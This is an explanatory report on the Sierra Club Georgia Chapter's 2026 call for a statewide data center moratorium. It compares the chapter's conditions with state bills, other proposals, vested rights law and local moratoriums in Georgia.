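# The Sierra Club Georgia Chapter's call for a statewide data center moratorium

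## What the chapter asked for and why

The Sierra Club Georgia Chapter demanded that Georgia stop new data center construction until seven groups of conditions are in place. The chapter, the state branch of a national environmental organization, counts more than 75,000 members and supporters. It published the call on its blog on October 19, 2026 and issued a press release the next day, about two weeks before Georgians elected a new governor and voted on seats on the commission that regulates the state's largest electric utility.

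The chapter calls for "a statewide moratorium on new data center construction in Georgia" until a list of "guardrails" is established (Sierra Club, 2026). A moratorium is a temporary legal halt, and "guardrails" is the chapter's word for the conditions that must be in place before the halt ends.

### Data centers and the Georgia market

A data center is a large building full of servers, the computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. In a September 2025 newsletter, the Sierra Club told its Georgia members that data centers are essential for cloud storage, online banking and social media. The servers run day and night and give off heat, so the building needs a steady supply of electricity, a cooling system, and backup power for outages.

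Artificial intelligence has greatly increased data centers' power use because its chips draw more power than conventional servers. CBRE's *State of the Market*, a 2026 review by a real estate services firm, says a rack (one cabinet) of conventional servers draws 3 to 10 kilowatts, which air can cool. A rack of the graphics processors that train and run AI models draws about 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Georgia's data center projects have grown too. The industry measures a data center's size by the maximum power it can draw, often in megawatts (MW). In 2018, the company DataBank put a 9 MW data center in a Georgia Tech tower, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC). Project Sail, proposed for 831 acres in Coweta County, would need an estimated 900 MW. In July 2026, OpenAI announced a 3,200 MW site in Effingham County, near Savannah, with roughly 350 times the capacity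 of the Georgia Tech data center.

Georgia had a head start in attracting data centers. Atlanta began as the end of a railroad line, and AJC's *Data Surge* (2025) recounts that telecommunications companies later laid fiber-optic cable along the railroad corridors because it was easy to do there. Foreign broadcasters who came for the 1996 Olympics needed even more cable. Many of the cables meet at 56 Marietta, a ten-story downtown building where networks connect to one another. Georgia Trend's *Data Center Dominance* (2025) also cites a reliable transmission grid and a utility with power to sell.

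State policy also helped attract data centers. In 2018 the legislature exempted data center equipment from sales tax. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Data Center Tax Exemption Summary Revised* (2025) gives the purpose as encouraging data centers to locate in the state. When Facebook chose Newton County that year, the Office of Governor Nathan Deal (2018) listed the state's economic development department, a four-county development authority, an electric cooperative and Georgia Power among the recruiters.

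Demand for data center space jumped after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, just as Northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster, was running short of land and electricity, and developers looked to Atlanta next. They had filed six applications for regional review of data centers in the 11-county Atlanta area from 2020 through 2022, and filed 44 more by the middle of 2025. According to AJC's *Data Centers in Georgia*, the area rose from sixth-largest market in 2022 to second-largest in the world by 2025.

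In the first half of 2026, Atlanta passed Northern Virginia in data center construction for the first time. The figures below come from the market review and CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026).

| Mid-2026 | Metro Atlanta | Northern Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Existing capacity | 1,803 MW | 4,497 MW |
| Under construction | 2,882 MW | 2,420 MW |
| Growth in construction over a year | 52.3% | 16.5% |

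Finishing every project under way would raise Atlanta's data center capacity from 1,803 MW to nearly 4,700 MW, more than Northern Virginia has today. These figures understate the state's total. CBRE mostly tracks space that companies rent out and, as AJC's *Atlanta surpasses Northern Virginia to lead US in data center construction* (2026) points out, typically omits buildings used by their owners. The figures also cover only metro Atlanta, so they exclude the campuses that developers have announced in South Georgia and on the coast.

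### Who controls what

Georgia Power, a regulated monopoly owned by Southern Company, forecasts demand, proposes the power plants and lines to meet it, and negotiates supply contracts with data center companies. Electric cooperatives also supply power and seek data center customers, and Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, a trade-press account of the mid-2026 figures, lists them among Georgia's attractions for developers.

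The five elected members of the Public Service Commission (PSC) approve Georgia Power's rates and new power plants. They approved an expansion of about 10 gigawatts in December 2025 and the utility's contract with OpenAI in August 2026. CBRE's *Atlanta Emerges as One of North America's Fastest Growing Data Center Hubs* (2026) cites the PSC's recent approvals as one of the things that set the Atlanta market apart.

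The legislature writes state tax law, including the data center exemption, and can set statewide rules on disclosure or on who pays for the grid. The governor can veto what it passes.

Cities and counties control zoning, which determines whether a data center may go on a given piece of land. They can also temporarily stop accepting projects, and Savannah's council was preparing to do so when *Coastal Georgia data center lockdown* (Van Brimmer, 2026) reported on its August vote. Development authorities, which are local bodies with appointed boards, recruit businesses and can grant property tax breaks. The state's Department of Community Affairs also reviews the largest projects for effects beyond the host community, and its review informs the local decision.

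### The seven guardrails

The chapter's conditions reach into the territory of every one of these bodies:

- Transparency: no non-disclosure agreements (contracts that bar officials or landowners from revealing a project's details) and no secret contracts. Data centers would have to report their energy use, water use and air emissions to the state, and the public could read the reports.
- Enforceability: every agreement has to carry penalties that can actually be applied.
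- Consumer protections: data centers pay their full cost of service, meaning everything a utility spends to serve them, new plants and power lines included, and none of it ever lands on other customers. The chapter wants a large load tariff, a published set of rates and terms for very large customers only. It also wants a separate rate class, so that regulators can compare what such customers cost with what they pay.
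- Clean energy: utilities meet all growth in data center demand with clean power, efficiency and programs that reduce or shift consumption, and not with fossil fuels. Large customers pay a charge that funds additional clean energy on the grid. Data centers also accept some demand flexibility, which means drawing less power when the grid is under strain.
- Air protection: backup power comes from clean energy and batteries. Where diesel generators are unavoidable, they run only in emergencies and meet Tier 4, the strictest federal emission standard for such engines. For diesel generators already in place, the chapter asks for a study of their combined emissions.
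- An end to tax breaks: the state eliminates the sales and use tax exemption, which the chapter expects to cost $3 billion in fiscal year 2027.
- Georgians put first: a community that accepts a data center receives investment of at least $1 million per megawatt of capacity. Data centers deliver the local jobs they promise or pay penalties, and Georgian contractors build them.

Some of these demands are firmer than others. The chapter writes that data centers "must" pay their full cost and that the exemption "must" end, but that clean energy "should" meet the new demand and batteries "should" replace diesel, with a fallback if they don't. It is unclear whether the halt would have to last until the "should" items are met too.

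### The reasons, and the complaint behind them

The chapter objects to data centers' energy use, the exhaust from their diesel generators, sediment washing into streams, and noise and light that it says harm people and wildlife. It adds that much remains unknown about how data centers affect local water systems. The chapter also says households are covering the costs of data centers and subsidizing some of the world's richest companies while those companies and Georgia Power earn record profits.

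The chapter wants construction stopped, rather than regulated as it proceeds, because it says the people in charge have already had their chance to regulate it. It counts 20 data center bills that failed in the 2026 session and more than 50 local governments that passed moratoria. It notes that Governor Brian Kemp vetoed a two-year pause in the tax break in 2024. It also faults "unelected officials" at development authorities for working with Georgia Power and the Georgia Chamber of Commerce to bring projects in.

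The complaint about the legislature is accurate. Bunch (2026) also found in *Where they stand* that lawmakers of both parties began the 2026 session eager to act but passed no proposal. The claim that the PSC has produced no "meaningful" regulation is more open to dispute. By mid-2025, the commission and Georgia Power had taken some steps that they say make data centers pay their share and keep those costs off other customers' bills. The disagreement is about whether those steps are enough.

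### What the call leaves open

The chapter set no size threshold. Taken literally, its proposed moratorium would cover both a 9 MW installation in a university tower and a 3,200 MW campus. By comparison, in July 2026 New York's governor limited a one-year pause on state environmental permits to data centers of 50 MW or more.

The chapter's moratorium would have no end date and would run until the guardrails exist. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, a frequent ally of the chapter, had asked for 18 months in *4 Reasons SACE Calls for 18-Month Moratorium* (2026). Only lawmakers can repeal the exemption, while a new rate class would normally come from the PSC, so inaction by any one body could keep the pause going indefinitely. The chapter doesn't say who would certify that the conditions had been met.

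The chapter also does not say whether the moratorium would cover projects that already have permits. "New data center construction" could mean only projects that nobody has yet proposed, or every building where work has not begun. With close to 2,900 MW under construction around Atlanta and more proposed, which reading applies probably matters more to the practical effect of a pause than any single guardrail does. Finally, the chapter criticizes the legislature and the PSC but does not say which body should impose the halt.

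Several of the chapter's stated concerns also have no matching condition, most clearly on water. The chapter raises sediment and the strain on local water systems but asks only for disclosure of water use, not for a cap, a rule on cooling technology, or a limit during drought. No condition addresses noise or light. The chapter criticizes property tax breaks but wants to abolish only the sales tax exemption. A state could therefore meet all seven conditions and leave in place much of what residents complain about at zoning hearings.

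### From a tax pause to a construction halt

The chapter's earlier positions on data centers stopped short of a moratorium. In April 2024 the Sierra Club (2024) criticized a deal that let Georgia Power build oil and gas turbines at Plant Yates and buy coal power from Mississippi, largely to serve data centers. A month later it backed HB 1192, the bill to suspend the sales tax exemption for two years and set up a study committee. In the Sierra Club's *Response to Gov. Kemp's veto of HB 1192*, the chapter's director called the bill "a positive step" in planning for a "relatively new industry". This wording suggests that the chapter expected the industry to grow and wanted the state to prepare for it.

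Through 2025 the chapter worked mainly on how data centers get built. It published a toolkit to help residents make sure new ones would be "good neighbors". It also wrote to the Department of Community Affairs, which had paused its regional reviews of data centers that July. In the Sierra Club's *Our communities deserve transparency and protection from power-hungry data centers* (2025), the chapter urged the department to resume the reviews and to recommend batteries and renewable energy instead of diesel backup, a forerunner of the air guardrail. By September 2025 the chapter had already gone further locally, with members near the Alabama line helping the city of LaGrange and Troup County adopt moratoriums.

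In the dispute over Georgia Power's expansion, the chapter accused the PSC in December 2025 of overriding its own expert staff, who had advised against new gas plants (Sierra Club, *Georgia's Utility Regulator Rushes Deal for Georgia Power Before Public Hearing*, 2025). The commissioners, two of whom were about to leave office, approved the 10 gigawatt plan on December 19. In January the chapter and two allied groups asked the PSC to reconsider now that the two commissioners' replacements had taken office (Sierra Club, *Environmental Groups Demand PSC Reconsider Data Center Energy Plan Overreach*).

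That same month, in the Sierra Club's *Data center’s inflated economic impact highlights the need for transparency* (2026), the chapter asked lawmakers for three bills: HB 528 on disclosure of electricity and water use, SB 34 to make data centers pay for grid upgrades, and HB 559 to end the tax break at the close of 2026, five years early. It was not yet seeking a halt. In October, the chapter included all three ideas among its guardrails. None of the bills had a provision like the $1 million per megawatt for host communities.

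Each of these routes failed over the following months. The PSC refused to reconsider in February, and the chapter and its allies challenged the gas expansion again in March (Sierra Club, 2026). When seven technology companies signed an "affordability pledge" with President Trump that month, the Sierra Club dismissed it as a promise without force and asked for state "guardrails" instead. The legislature adjourned without passing a bill. In August the chapter joined a formal objection to the OpenAI contract. NRDC's *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power* quotes chapter organizer Hannah Baker as saying the utility wanted "absolute authority with no accountability". The PSC approved the contract two weeks later.

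By the time the chapter called for a moratorium, it had lost before both the regulator and the legislature. It was joining others who already wanted a halt. Senator Raphael Warnock had demanded a statewide one in August, according to his office's *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*, and Keisha Lance Bottoms, the Democratic candidate for governor, was campaigning on a pause.

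Georgia Power and the industry appear not to have responded publicly to the October call, though developers had made their general argument well before it. Pete Marin, chief executive of the Atlanta developer T5, told the AJC in 2025 that data center companies move like "a swarm of bees." He said that if Georgia stops being welcoming, they will find the next best state, and the demand is hard to bring back. On November 4, the chapter celebrated Bottoms's election as governor and a change of control at the PSC.

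## How a statewide pause could be imposed

Georgia's constitution gives zoning power to local governments, which complicates what would seem the simplest way to impose the moratorium, a state law forbidding new data centers. Article IX provides that each county and city "may exercise the power of zoning" and lets the legislature set procedures, such as requiring a public hearing before a rezoning. Lawmakers can't use Article IX to bar data centers from a parcel, or from every parcel in Georgia, so a statewide halt needs another legal basis.

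Two bills filed in 2026 relied on Article III, Section VI, Paragraph II(a)(1). That paragraph allows the legislature to pass "restrictions upon land use" to protect the "natural resources, environment, and vital areas of this state".

The state already limits what local governments and landowners can do. A lawyer's outline, *Local Government Environmental Regulation In Georgia*, lists the Coastal Marshlands Protection Act of 1970 and the Shore Protection Act as state environmental statutes. It also describes a softer requirement, that local governments include environmental criteria from the Department of Natural Resources in their plans to keep their "qualified" status with the state. ACCG, the association of Georgia's county governments, advises counties that several state planning laws bind them whether or not they adopt land-use ordinances.

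Unlike the marsh and shore laws, which protect particular kinds of places, a data center moratorium would restrict one kind of building everywhere, whether in a wetland or an industrial park. Its defenders could answer that the constitutional text contains no geographic limit and that data centers draw on water and air across the state. A developer's lawyers would probably argue that it is really zoning. They could also question why a moratorium meant to protect rivers would stop a small server building but allow a factory that uses far more water. Neither bill became law, so no court had to decide whether either was constitutional.

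Congress could impose a pause without involving the state constitution. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a national moratorium bill in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House companion in June, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy says it would support a well-designed national pause but doubts that Congress will pass one, so it turned to the states.

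### House Bill 1012

Representative Ruwa Romman, a Duluth Democrat then running for governor, filed the shorter of the two bills, the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1012* (2026), with three co-sponsors. It is two pages long, and most of its practical effect depends on three clauses.

The bill opens with a finding that data centers are "a valuable economic resource" but that the state should pause construction until it fully understands their impact. The next sentence repeats the constitution's language about natural resources, environment and vital areas nearly word for word, to tie the bill to the Article III power. Romman gave a more practical reason in Axios' *Georgia emerges as a battleground over AI data centers* (2026), saying that officials needed time to study water use, energy use and actual revenue before they wrote regulations, rather than rely on projections.

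The definition of a data center covers a facility, campus or linked group of facilities that houses working servers and was developed to "cool, secure, and connect data associated with applications and services". It sets no minimum size. A 900 MW campus clearly qualifies, and read literally, the definition also covers a small server building that a hospital or university puts up for its own use.

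The main clause bars counties, cities, local authorities and other political subdivisions from issuing permits, licenses or certificates that would allow a data center to be built or developed. It covers those issued under four titles of the state code, which deal with local government, buildings, natural resources and fire safety. A developer can't lawfully build without a building permit, so the clause would in effect have halted construction, although it doesn't regulate builders directly.

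The clause binds local bodies, not state agencies, so the state could have kept granting air permits for backup generators. Georgia Power could have kept signing supply contracts, and development authorities could have kept offering property tax breaks. City councils might also have kept rezoning farmland for data centers, even though nobody could build them yet, because a vote to rezone land is not obviously a "permit".

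The last clause exempts permits issued before July 1, 2026, even though the ban was to start as soon as the governor signed the bill. If Governor Kemp had signed it in May, a county that issued a permit in June would have violated the ban, but the permit would have been exempt. In practice, the pause would have begun on July 1, giving developers several weeks after the signing to rush to get permits.

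The ban would have lasted about eight months, until March 1, 2027. Georgia's legislature convenes in January and usually works until late March or early April, so construction could have resumed before lawmakers finished deciding what rules should replace the ban. Romman wanted officials to gather data, but the bill did not create a study body or assign anyone to do it.

### House Bill 1059

Representative Derrick Jackson, a Democrat from Tyrone, and four co-sponsors filed a longer and more ambitious bill, *House Bill 1059* (2026). It uses the same definition of a data center as Romman's bill, with no size threshold, and the same constitutional paragraph. Its ban on local permits would have lasted two and a half years, from July 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028. Permits issued before the start date would have been exempt, and because the bill would have taken effect on that same date, it avoided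 the overlap in Romman's version.

The findings are broader than Romman's. They cite about 93 data centers operating or planned in Georgia, strain on the grid and water supply, noise, diesel exhaust, household utility costs, and the loss of land that might have been used for housing. Some of these have little to do with natural resources. A court asked to uphold the ban under Article III would probably give much more weight to the findings on water and air than to those on property values.

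The wording of Jackson's bill also left a gap. Both bills would have banned permits issued under "this title" and three other titles. In Romman's bill, "this title" meant Title 36 of the state code, on local government. Jackson's bill would have gone into Title 46, on public utilities, so the same phrase left out permits issued under Title 36. Its ban would still have covered building, land-disturbance and fire-safety permits, which is enough to stop construction, but developers could have argued that it did not apply to approvals based only on local government law.

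Jackson's bill did create a study body, the Data Center Impact Assessment Commission, with 14 members:

| Who fills the seats | Seats |
|---|---|
| Governor | 3: one each from an investor-owned utility, Georgia Transmission (which runs power lines for the cooperatives) and an electric cooperative |
| Speaker of the House and president of the Senate | 4 |
| Minority leaders of the two chambers | 2 |
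| Chair of the Public Service Commission | 2: commissioners or people chosen in their place |
| Heads of the economic development, community affairs and technology agencies, or their designees | 3 |

The bill guaranteed three commission seats to the power sector and none to residents, local governments, environmental groups or data center companies. State agencies would have had to give the commission information, but it could only "request" testimony and documents from anyone else, so a company could have declined to disclose its water use.

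The commission was to study cumulative impacts for three years and report by October 1, 2029. The ban would have expired nine months before that deadline, so counties could have resumed issuing permits in January 2029 under rules described as "insufficient" in the bill's findings. Without a special session, lawmakers could not have acted on the report until January 2030. The commission also had to recommend a "state-wide zoning ordinance" or a model ordinance for local governments to adopt. A binding statewide ordinance would raise the Article IX problem again.

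Both bills were among the data center measures that failed in the 2026 session, according to Axios' *Data center fight hits Georgia politics* (2026). That session ended a two-year term, and unfinished bills do not carry over to the next term, so supporters would have to file new ones in 2027.

A new version could easily fix the dates, but the missing size threshold is a more serious flaw. In an appendix to its own call for a pause, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy argues that data centers differ so much that regulators should set rules by workload. Cloud storage grows fairly steadily, cryptocurrency mines can switch off within seconds, and AI training campuses draw enormous, concentrated loads. A threshold would exempt the small buildings that few people object to. It would also make the ban easier to defend in court, because it is easier to show that a 900 MW campus affects a region's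 water and air than to show that every server building does.

### Dates, conditions and guarantees

Romman's and Jackson's pauses end on a fixed date even if no one has written new rules, while the Sierra Club chapter's pause ends only when its guardrails exist. A fixed date lets the industry wait, and lawmakers who oppose regulation need only block bills until the ban lapses. Under the chapter's version, developers can't build until new laws pass, so they have a reason to lobby for guardrails they might otherwise fight. But lawmakers who want no data centers at all could keep them out by blocking the guardrails.

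An open-ended ban also carries more legal risk because it is harder to present as temporary. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium was not automatically a taking of property that required compensation. It added that moratoria longer than a year may deserve special skepticism.

When the moratorium could end also depends on what "established" means. The Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Next Chapter of Data Center Policy in Georgia* compares a statute protecting ratepayers with a PSC rule. Future commissioners can't weaken a statute, but the PSC can adjust its rate decisions as conditions change. If a PSC rule were enough to satisfy one of the chapter's conditions, a later commission could weaken the rule after the moratorium ended. If only a statute counted, the legislature would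 have to write electricity rate policy that it has usually left to the PSC.

Senator Raphael Warnock's August proposal would release projects one at a time. According to The Current GA's *Warnock calls for data center moratorium in Georgia* (2026), he blamed a "feckless" Congress for leaving states and towns in "a race to the bottom". The Office of Senator Raphael Warnock set out five conditions for lifting the halt for a particular project:

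- The data center causes no increase in water or electric bills.
- Its developer gets no "sweetheart tax giveaways".
- There are no non-disclosure agreements.
- It will not cause air or water pollution.
- There is "no ambiguity" about noise and light pollution.

Warnock's plan rewards each builder for its own actions. Under the chapter's plan, a company that paid all its own grid costs and used batteries for backup would still have to wait for the legislature to repeal the sales tax exemption. That company could presumably build under Warnock's plan if it declined the tax break. His conditions also cover noise and light, which the chapter's do not.

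Warnock's conditions would be hard to apply as worded. Any diesel generator emits some pollution during testing, so a strict reading of the fourth condition would exclude most data centers. A looser reading would need a numerical limit, which Warnock didn't give. It would be even harder to prove that a project will never raise anyone's electric bill. An agency would have to judge the evidence, and Warnock didn't name one. As a US senator, he can't vote in Georgia's legislature, so a state lawmaker would have to turn the idea into a licensing law.

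The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy wants an 18-month pause on "new large data centers" in Georgia and four neighboring states, though its announcement gives no megawatt figure for "large". The alliance defends the length partly by noting that legislators in other states had chosen the same period. It also argues that if developers believe the AI race will be decided in 18 months, the region can reasonably take that long before committing itself to decades of fossil fuel plants.

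The alliance wants specific rules by the end of the pause:

- no non-disclosure agreements with public bodies
- enforceable limits on air pollution and noise, plus cooling systems that recirculate their water
- rules that make data centers pay for the generation and grid they need
- public reporting of energy and water use by type of workload

These overlap heavily with the chapter's guardrails, but the pause would end whether or not anyone adopted them. In *4 Reasons the Southeast Should Pause the Data Center Gold Rush*, the alliance's article making its case, Smith wrote that "a pause is not a no, at least not yet," leaving room for a stricter position later.

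A legislature could end the pause when the guardrails are in place or after 18 months, whichever comes first, though none of the Georgia proposals does this. Developers would have a reason to support the guardrails, and no single official could extend the pause indefinitely by refusing to act.

### What a governor could do alone

Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms campaigned on a moratorium. Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Data center crackdown emerges as Keisha Lance Bottoms’ first big test*, report on a post-election analysis by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, "Expected impact of Georgia's 2026 elections on data center regulation". The firm questioned whether a governor could impose a statewide moratorium through executive action alone, but thought a temporary or more targeted pause was possible, particularly if the new administration could "align with the General Assembly"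 on concerns about resources or ratepayers.

It is doubtful that the governor could impose a pause by executive order, because counties issue the building permits. A governor can direct state agencies, but county building departments answer to county commissions. An order to stop county permits would need a law authorizing it, and Article III of the state constitution gives the power over land use to the legislature.

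State permits are a more promising target. New York's governor imposed a one-year pause that applies to discretionary environmental permits, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Georgia's Environmental Protection Division handles air permits for large banks of diesel generators, so a similar order could delay a campus that depends on those generators. But if a permit is not discretionary, because a statute requires the agency to grant it to any applicant who meets the standards, an applicant could sue over the order. A project that used batteries for backup might not need the permit at all.

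A governor also has weaker tools. The state's economic development department could stop recruiting data centers. Bottoms has pledged to issue an order pausing their tax incentives, which would make projects more expensive without forbidding them. The Department of Community Affairs could change its reviews of large projects, but those reviews are only advisory.

A governor would need legislation to impose a real halt. The governor can propose a bill, call a special session to consider it, and sign it, but only the legislature can pass it.

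### What the PSC could do

The PSC controls access to grid power, which almost every large data center needs. It could refuse to approve new Georgia Power plants, reject individual supply contracts, or attach terms that make a company wait until the grid can serve it. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy favors this route because every project needs a grid connection and new generation, and because the group has long experience arguing cases before the commission.

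None of this would amount to a construction moratorium, because the PSC doesn't issue building permits. A developer could build while waiting for electricity, or generate power on site. The commission also doesn't set the rates of electric cooperatives or city-owned utilities. Georgia law lets most new customers with demand of at least 900 kilowatts choose their supplier, and any large data center needs many times that much. A company that Georgia Power turned away could approach a cooperative instead.

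Timing also limits the commission, because withdrawing its approvals of the 10 gigawatt expansion and the OpenAI contract would be harder than denying the next request. Law360's *Ga. Utility Board Likely To Tighten Rules For Data Centers* cites experts who expect the commission's new Democratic majority to be tougher on big power users, but who also expect legal limits and the slow pace of energy planning to reduce the near-term effect.

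### Vested rights

Even a valid moratorium would not stop every project. Georgia courts protect a developer who has gone far enough under the existing rules, and they call that protection a vested right. The Georgia Supreme Court's *WMM Properties, Inc. v. Cobb County*, decided in 1986, is the standard account. A practitioner's guide, *Vested Rights, Grandfathering, And Moratoria*, counts four types in it. A developer's right can rest on:

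- A permit the local government has already issued. The developer may build under it despite a later rule change, even without having spent much money in reliance on it.
- A properly filed application, which the local government must judge under the law in force at the time of filing.
- A development plan that officials have approved, formally or informally.
- Official assurances that a permit will probably issue, followed by substantial spending in reliance on them and on the existing zoning.

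An issued permit is the safest of these, but *Zoning Land Use in Georgia*, a training document for zoning administrators, cites a 2003 decision that a building permit creates a vested right only if the developer obtained it legally and the local government validly issued it.

The closest disputes involve official assurances. In *Cannon v. Clayton County* (1985), the Georgia Supreme Court held that the county could not use a later moratorium on permits to defeat the rights of landowners who had been assured of a permit and had spent money beyond the purchase price. Buying the land is not enough by itself. The owners in *Meeks v. City of Buford* had held their property since 1986 under an old variance, which is permission to depart from a zoning rule, but they lost because they had not spent significant money in reliance on it or on any official assurance.

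Forsyth County commissioners adopted a moratorium on lots of a certain size before a landowner named Carson applied for a land-disturbance permit. The Georgia Court of Appeals first ruled that Carson had a vested right to develop such lots, relying partly on a discussion with a county official in March 2016. The Georgia Supreme Court found that the lower court was wrong to treat that discussion as an assurance. When the case returned, the Court of Appeals upheld the moratorium in *Carson v. Brown* (2023).

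These cases involved counties and cities, but the legislature would face a similar limit. Georgia's constitution forbids any "retroactive law", and a statute that canceled vested rights would be open to challenge on that ground. The exemptions in HB 1012 and HB 1059 covered only the first type of vested right, an issued permit. Developers with a pending application, an approved plan or a firm assurance would have had to rely on the courts.

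Another 2026 proposal, a substitute version of the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1442*, would have put more of this protection into statute. It would have exempted property from a local moratorium if the local government had, in good faith, approved or confirmed an identified development in writing. It covered only moratoria that counties and cities adopt, so it would not have limited a statewide one.

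### One project under each design

Suppose a developer bought land for a 300 MW campus in 2025, and the county rezoned it for data centers in March 2026. The developer applied for its first building permit on September 1, 2026. To compare the proposals on the same terms, assume that each pause began on July 1, 2026, and that the developer has no vested right.

| Design | When the county could issue the permit | What has to happen first |
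|---|---|---|
| HB 1012 | March 2027, a six-month wait | Nothing |
| Southern Alliance for Clean Energy | January 2028, a 16-month wait | Nothing, though the alliance wants new rules by then |
| HB 1059 | January 2029, a 28-month wait | Nothing; the study is due nine months later |
| Warnock | Once this project qualifies | The developer meets five conditions |
| Sierra Club chapter | No set date | The state puts all seven guardrails in place |
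| Governor's order on state permits | At once | Nothing, but the developer may lack an air permit for its generators |
| PSC limits on new supply | At once | Nothing, but the building may lack grid power |

The Sierra Club row is based on the broader reading of "new data center construction", which includes projects already proposed. If the phrase covers only projects not yet proposed, this campus could go ahead immediately.

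Vested rights could change the result in the first five rows. The rezoning alone would not protect the developer. But if the county's planning director had written in April 2026 that the county would issue the permit once the drawings met the building code, and the developer had then spent $6 million on engineering and access roads before the pause, the case would closely resemble *Cannon*. A court might well order the county to issue the permit. After the Forsyth County case, a friendly remark at a meeting would probably not be enough. If the developer had filed a complete application in June, it could argue that the county must judge the application under June's rules, even though HB 1012 exempted only permits already issued.

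According to the zoning administrators' training document, the developer would have to bring its claim to the county before going to court. Under a state ban, the county might agree with the developer but still be unable to issue the permit without a court order.

A large campus could also be only partly exempt, because both bills exempted individual permits rather than whole projects. If the county had issued a permit for the first of six buildings in June 2026, the developer could have finished that building but would have had to wait to build the other five, unless it could show that the county had approved the whole plan.

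## What pauses have done in Georgia and other states

Georgia cities and counties have been imposing local data center moratoriums since March 2025, when Douglas County declared a 90-day pause. Most of these pauses are too recent to have changed what gets built, but a few have led to new rules, an outright ban or, in Coweta County, approval of the project that prompted the pause.

### Counting the local moratoriums

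Published counts of these pauses range from eight to more than 50, mainly because people counted at different times and by different rules. In October 2025, GPB's *Wave of data center ordinances sweep through Ga. counties* (2025) reported eight pauses adopted since March. *Georgia Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory, lists 24 as of April 2026, adopted by 18 counties and six cities, with 14 still in force. *Freeze, Study, Regulate, Repeat*, a June 2026 review by the law firm Thompson Hine, gives a figure of "at least 12." It names only counties and omits some whose pauses were still running, such as Thomas County, which adopted a 12-month moratorium in January.

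A July letter to the Environmental Protection Agency, published in the Office of Senator Raphael Warnock's *Warnock Calls for Community Protections from Data Centers*, also gives a count of 24, but its list includes Crawford and Gordon counties, which the April inventory lacks. By August, a Georgia Tech tracker listed almost 40 local governments, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The Sierra Club chapter's figure of "more than 50" came two months later and covers "the last several years".

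The chapter's number is plausible, but nobody can check it directly because the chapter published no list. The April inventory omits five of Thompson Hine's 12 counties, so the two lists together name 29 governments. News reports name at least eight more: Bartow, Cherokee and Liberty counties and the cities of Hampton, Marietta, Savannah, Bloomingdale and Garden City. That brings the total to at least 37 without a systematic search, and pauses were still spreading through southeast Georgia in October. The chapter's figure appears to be cumulative, so its 50 governments may include some whose pauses have ended.

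National counts vary even more. The National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or ban, while McGuireWoods counts more than 100 that enacted bans or restrictions. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites reporting by the news site Heatmap of over 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centers. The last two counts could include restrictions that don't pause development, such as a minimum distance from houses.

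### From a pause to permanent rules

Local governments usually say they need a pause to write rules. By April 2026, four of the 24 in the inventory had clearly finished:

| Government | Pause began | Permanent rules | What the rules do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coweta County | May 2025 | December 2025 | Set countywide standards for data centers |
| Social Circle | September 2025 | After two 90-day terms | Require a special-use permit even in industrial zones, plus impact studies, screening and noise standards |
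| Athens-Clarke County | December 2025 | April 2026 | Allow data centers in heavy industrial zones, with tighter review and cooling systems that recirculate water |
| Fayetteville | January 2026 | March 2026 | Prohibit new data centers in every zoning district |

Fayetteville took only five weeks, probably because a ban is much easier to write than a set of standards. AJC describes a small but growing number of Georgia cities that have banned or greatly restricted data centers. One city has considered lifting its ban. Its mayor said that restrictions could keep data centers away from schools, churches and homes, according to 95.5 WSB's *As Georgia communities restrict data centers, one city considers lifting its ban* (2026).

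Other pauses seem to have lapsed before local governments adopted any rules. The inventory lists the pauses in Douglas County, Roswell, LaGrange and Troup County as expired, and for each it records a review of the local code but no finished ordinance. LaGrange and Troup County are the two places where the chapter's members had helped win a pause.

DeKalb County, on the east side of Atlanta, has extended a 100-day pause to almost 15 months. Its commissioners adopted the pause by a 4-3 vote on July 8, 2025, because the zoning code had no specific rules for data centers, according to Bisnow's *DeKalb County Joins Neighbors With Temporary Data Center Ban*. A developer had proposed a campus of about a million square feet in Ellenwood. The county extended the pause several times, most recently to September 30, 2026.

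DeKalb County used the time to draft rules. According to the county's *Data Center Text Amendment*, its planners researched the industry and met with community partners to balance economic development against residents' welfare. The rules sort data centers by size and restrict the largest to industrial and light industrial land. Thompson Hine describes the rules as adopted, but WSB-TV's *DeKalb County extends data center moratorium another 100 days* (2026) reported in June that residents and county leaders still needed time to review what would become the final proposal.

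DeKalb is not unusual. Thompson Hine noted in June that most of Georgia's active moratoriums would expire in late 2026 and that permanent ordinances would replace them. Several governments extended their pauses instead:

- Cobb County adopted a 180-day pause in February and added another 180 days in August, which takes it into 2027, according to WSB-TV's *Cobb County commission extends data center moratorium 180 days* (2026).
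- Cherokee County more than doubled the length of its pause in August. It still had no dedicated data center ordinance, as WSB-TV's *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote* (2026) points out.
- Marietta voted in November to continue its pause until the end of 2027, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta city extends data center moratorium through end of 2027* (2026).
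- Bulloch County, which began with 90 days in February, added six more months on December 1, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months* (2026).

Commissioners may have extended their pauses because the first terms were too short. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recommends at least 180 days so that residents have a real chance to take part, and many of Georgia's pauses began at 90. Commissioners may also have used extensions to keep data centers out without voting to ban them. The votes alone can't show which reason applied, and the same commission may have had both.

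Governments can also write rules without a pause. Thompson Hine quotes a count of 57 local governments (34 counties and 23 cities) that had drafted data center language for their development codes by June 5, 2026. Two months later, the Georgia Tech tracker listed fewer than 40 with moratoriums, so at least 17 must have started on rules without stopping applications. A pause keeps developers from rushing to file under the old code while new rules are being drafted, then claiming a vested right to build under it.

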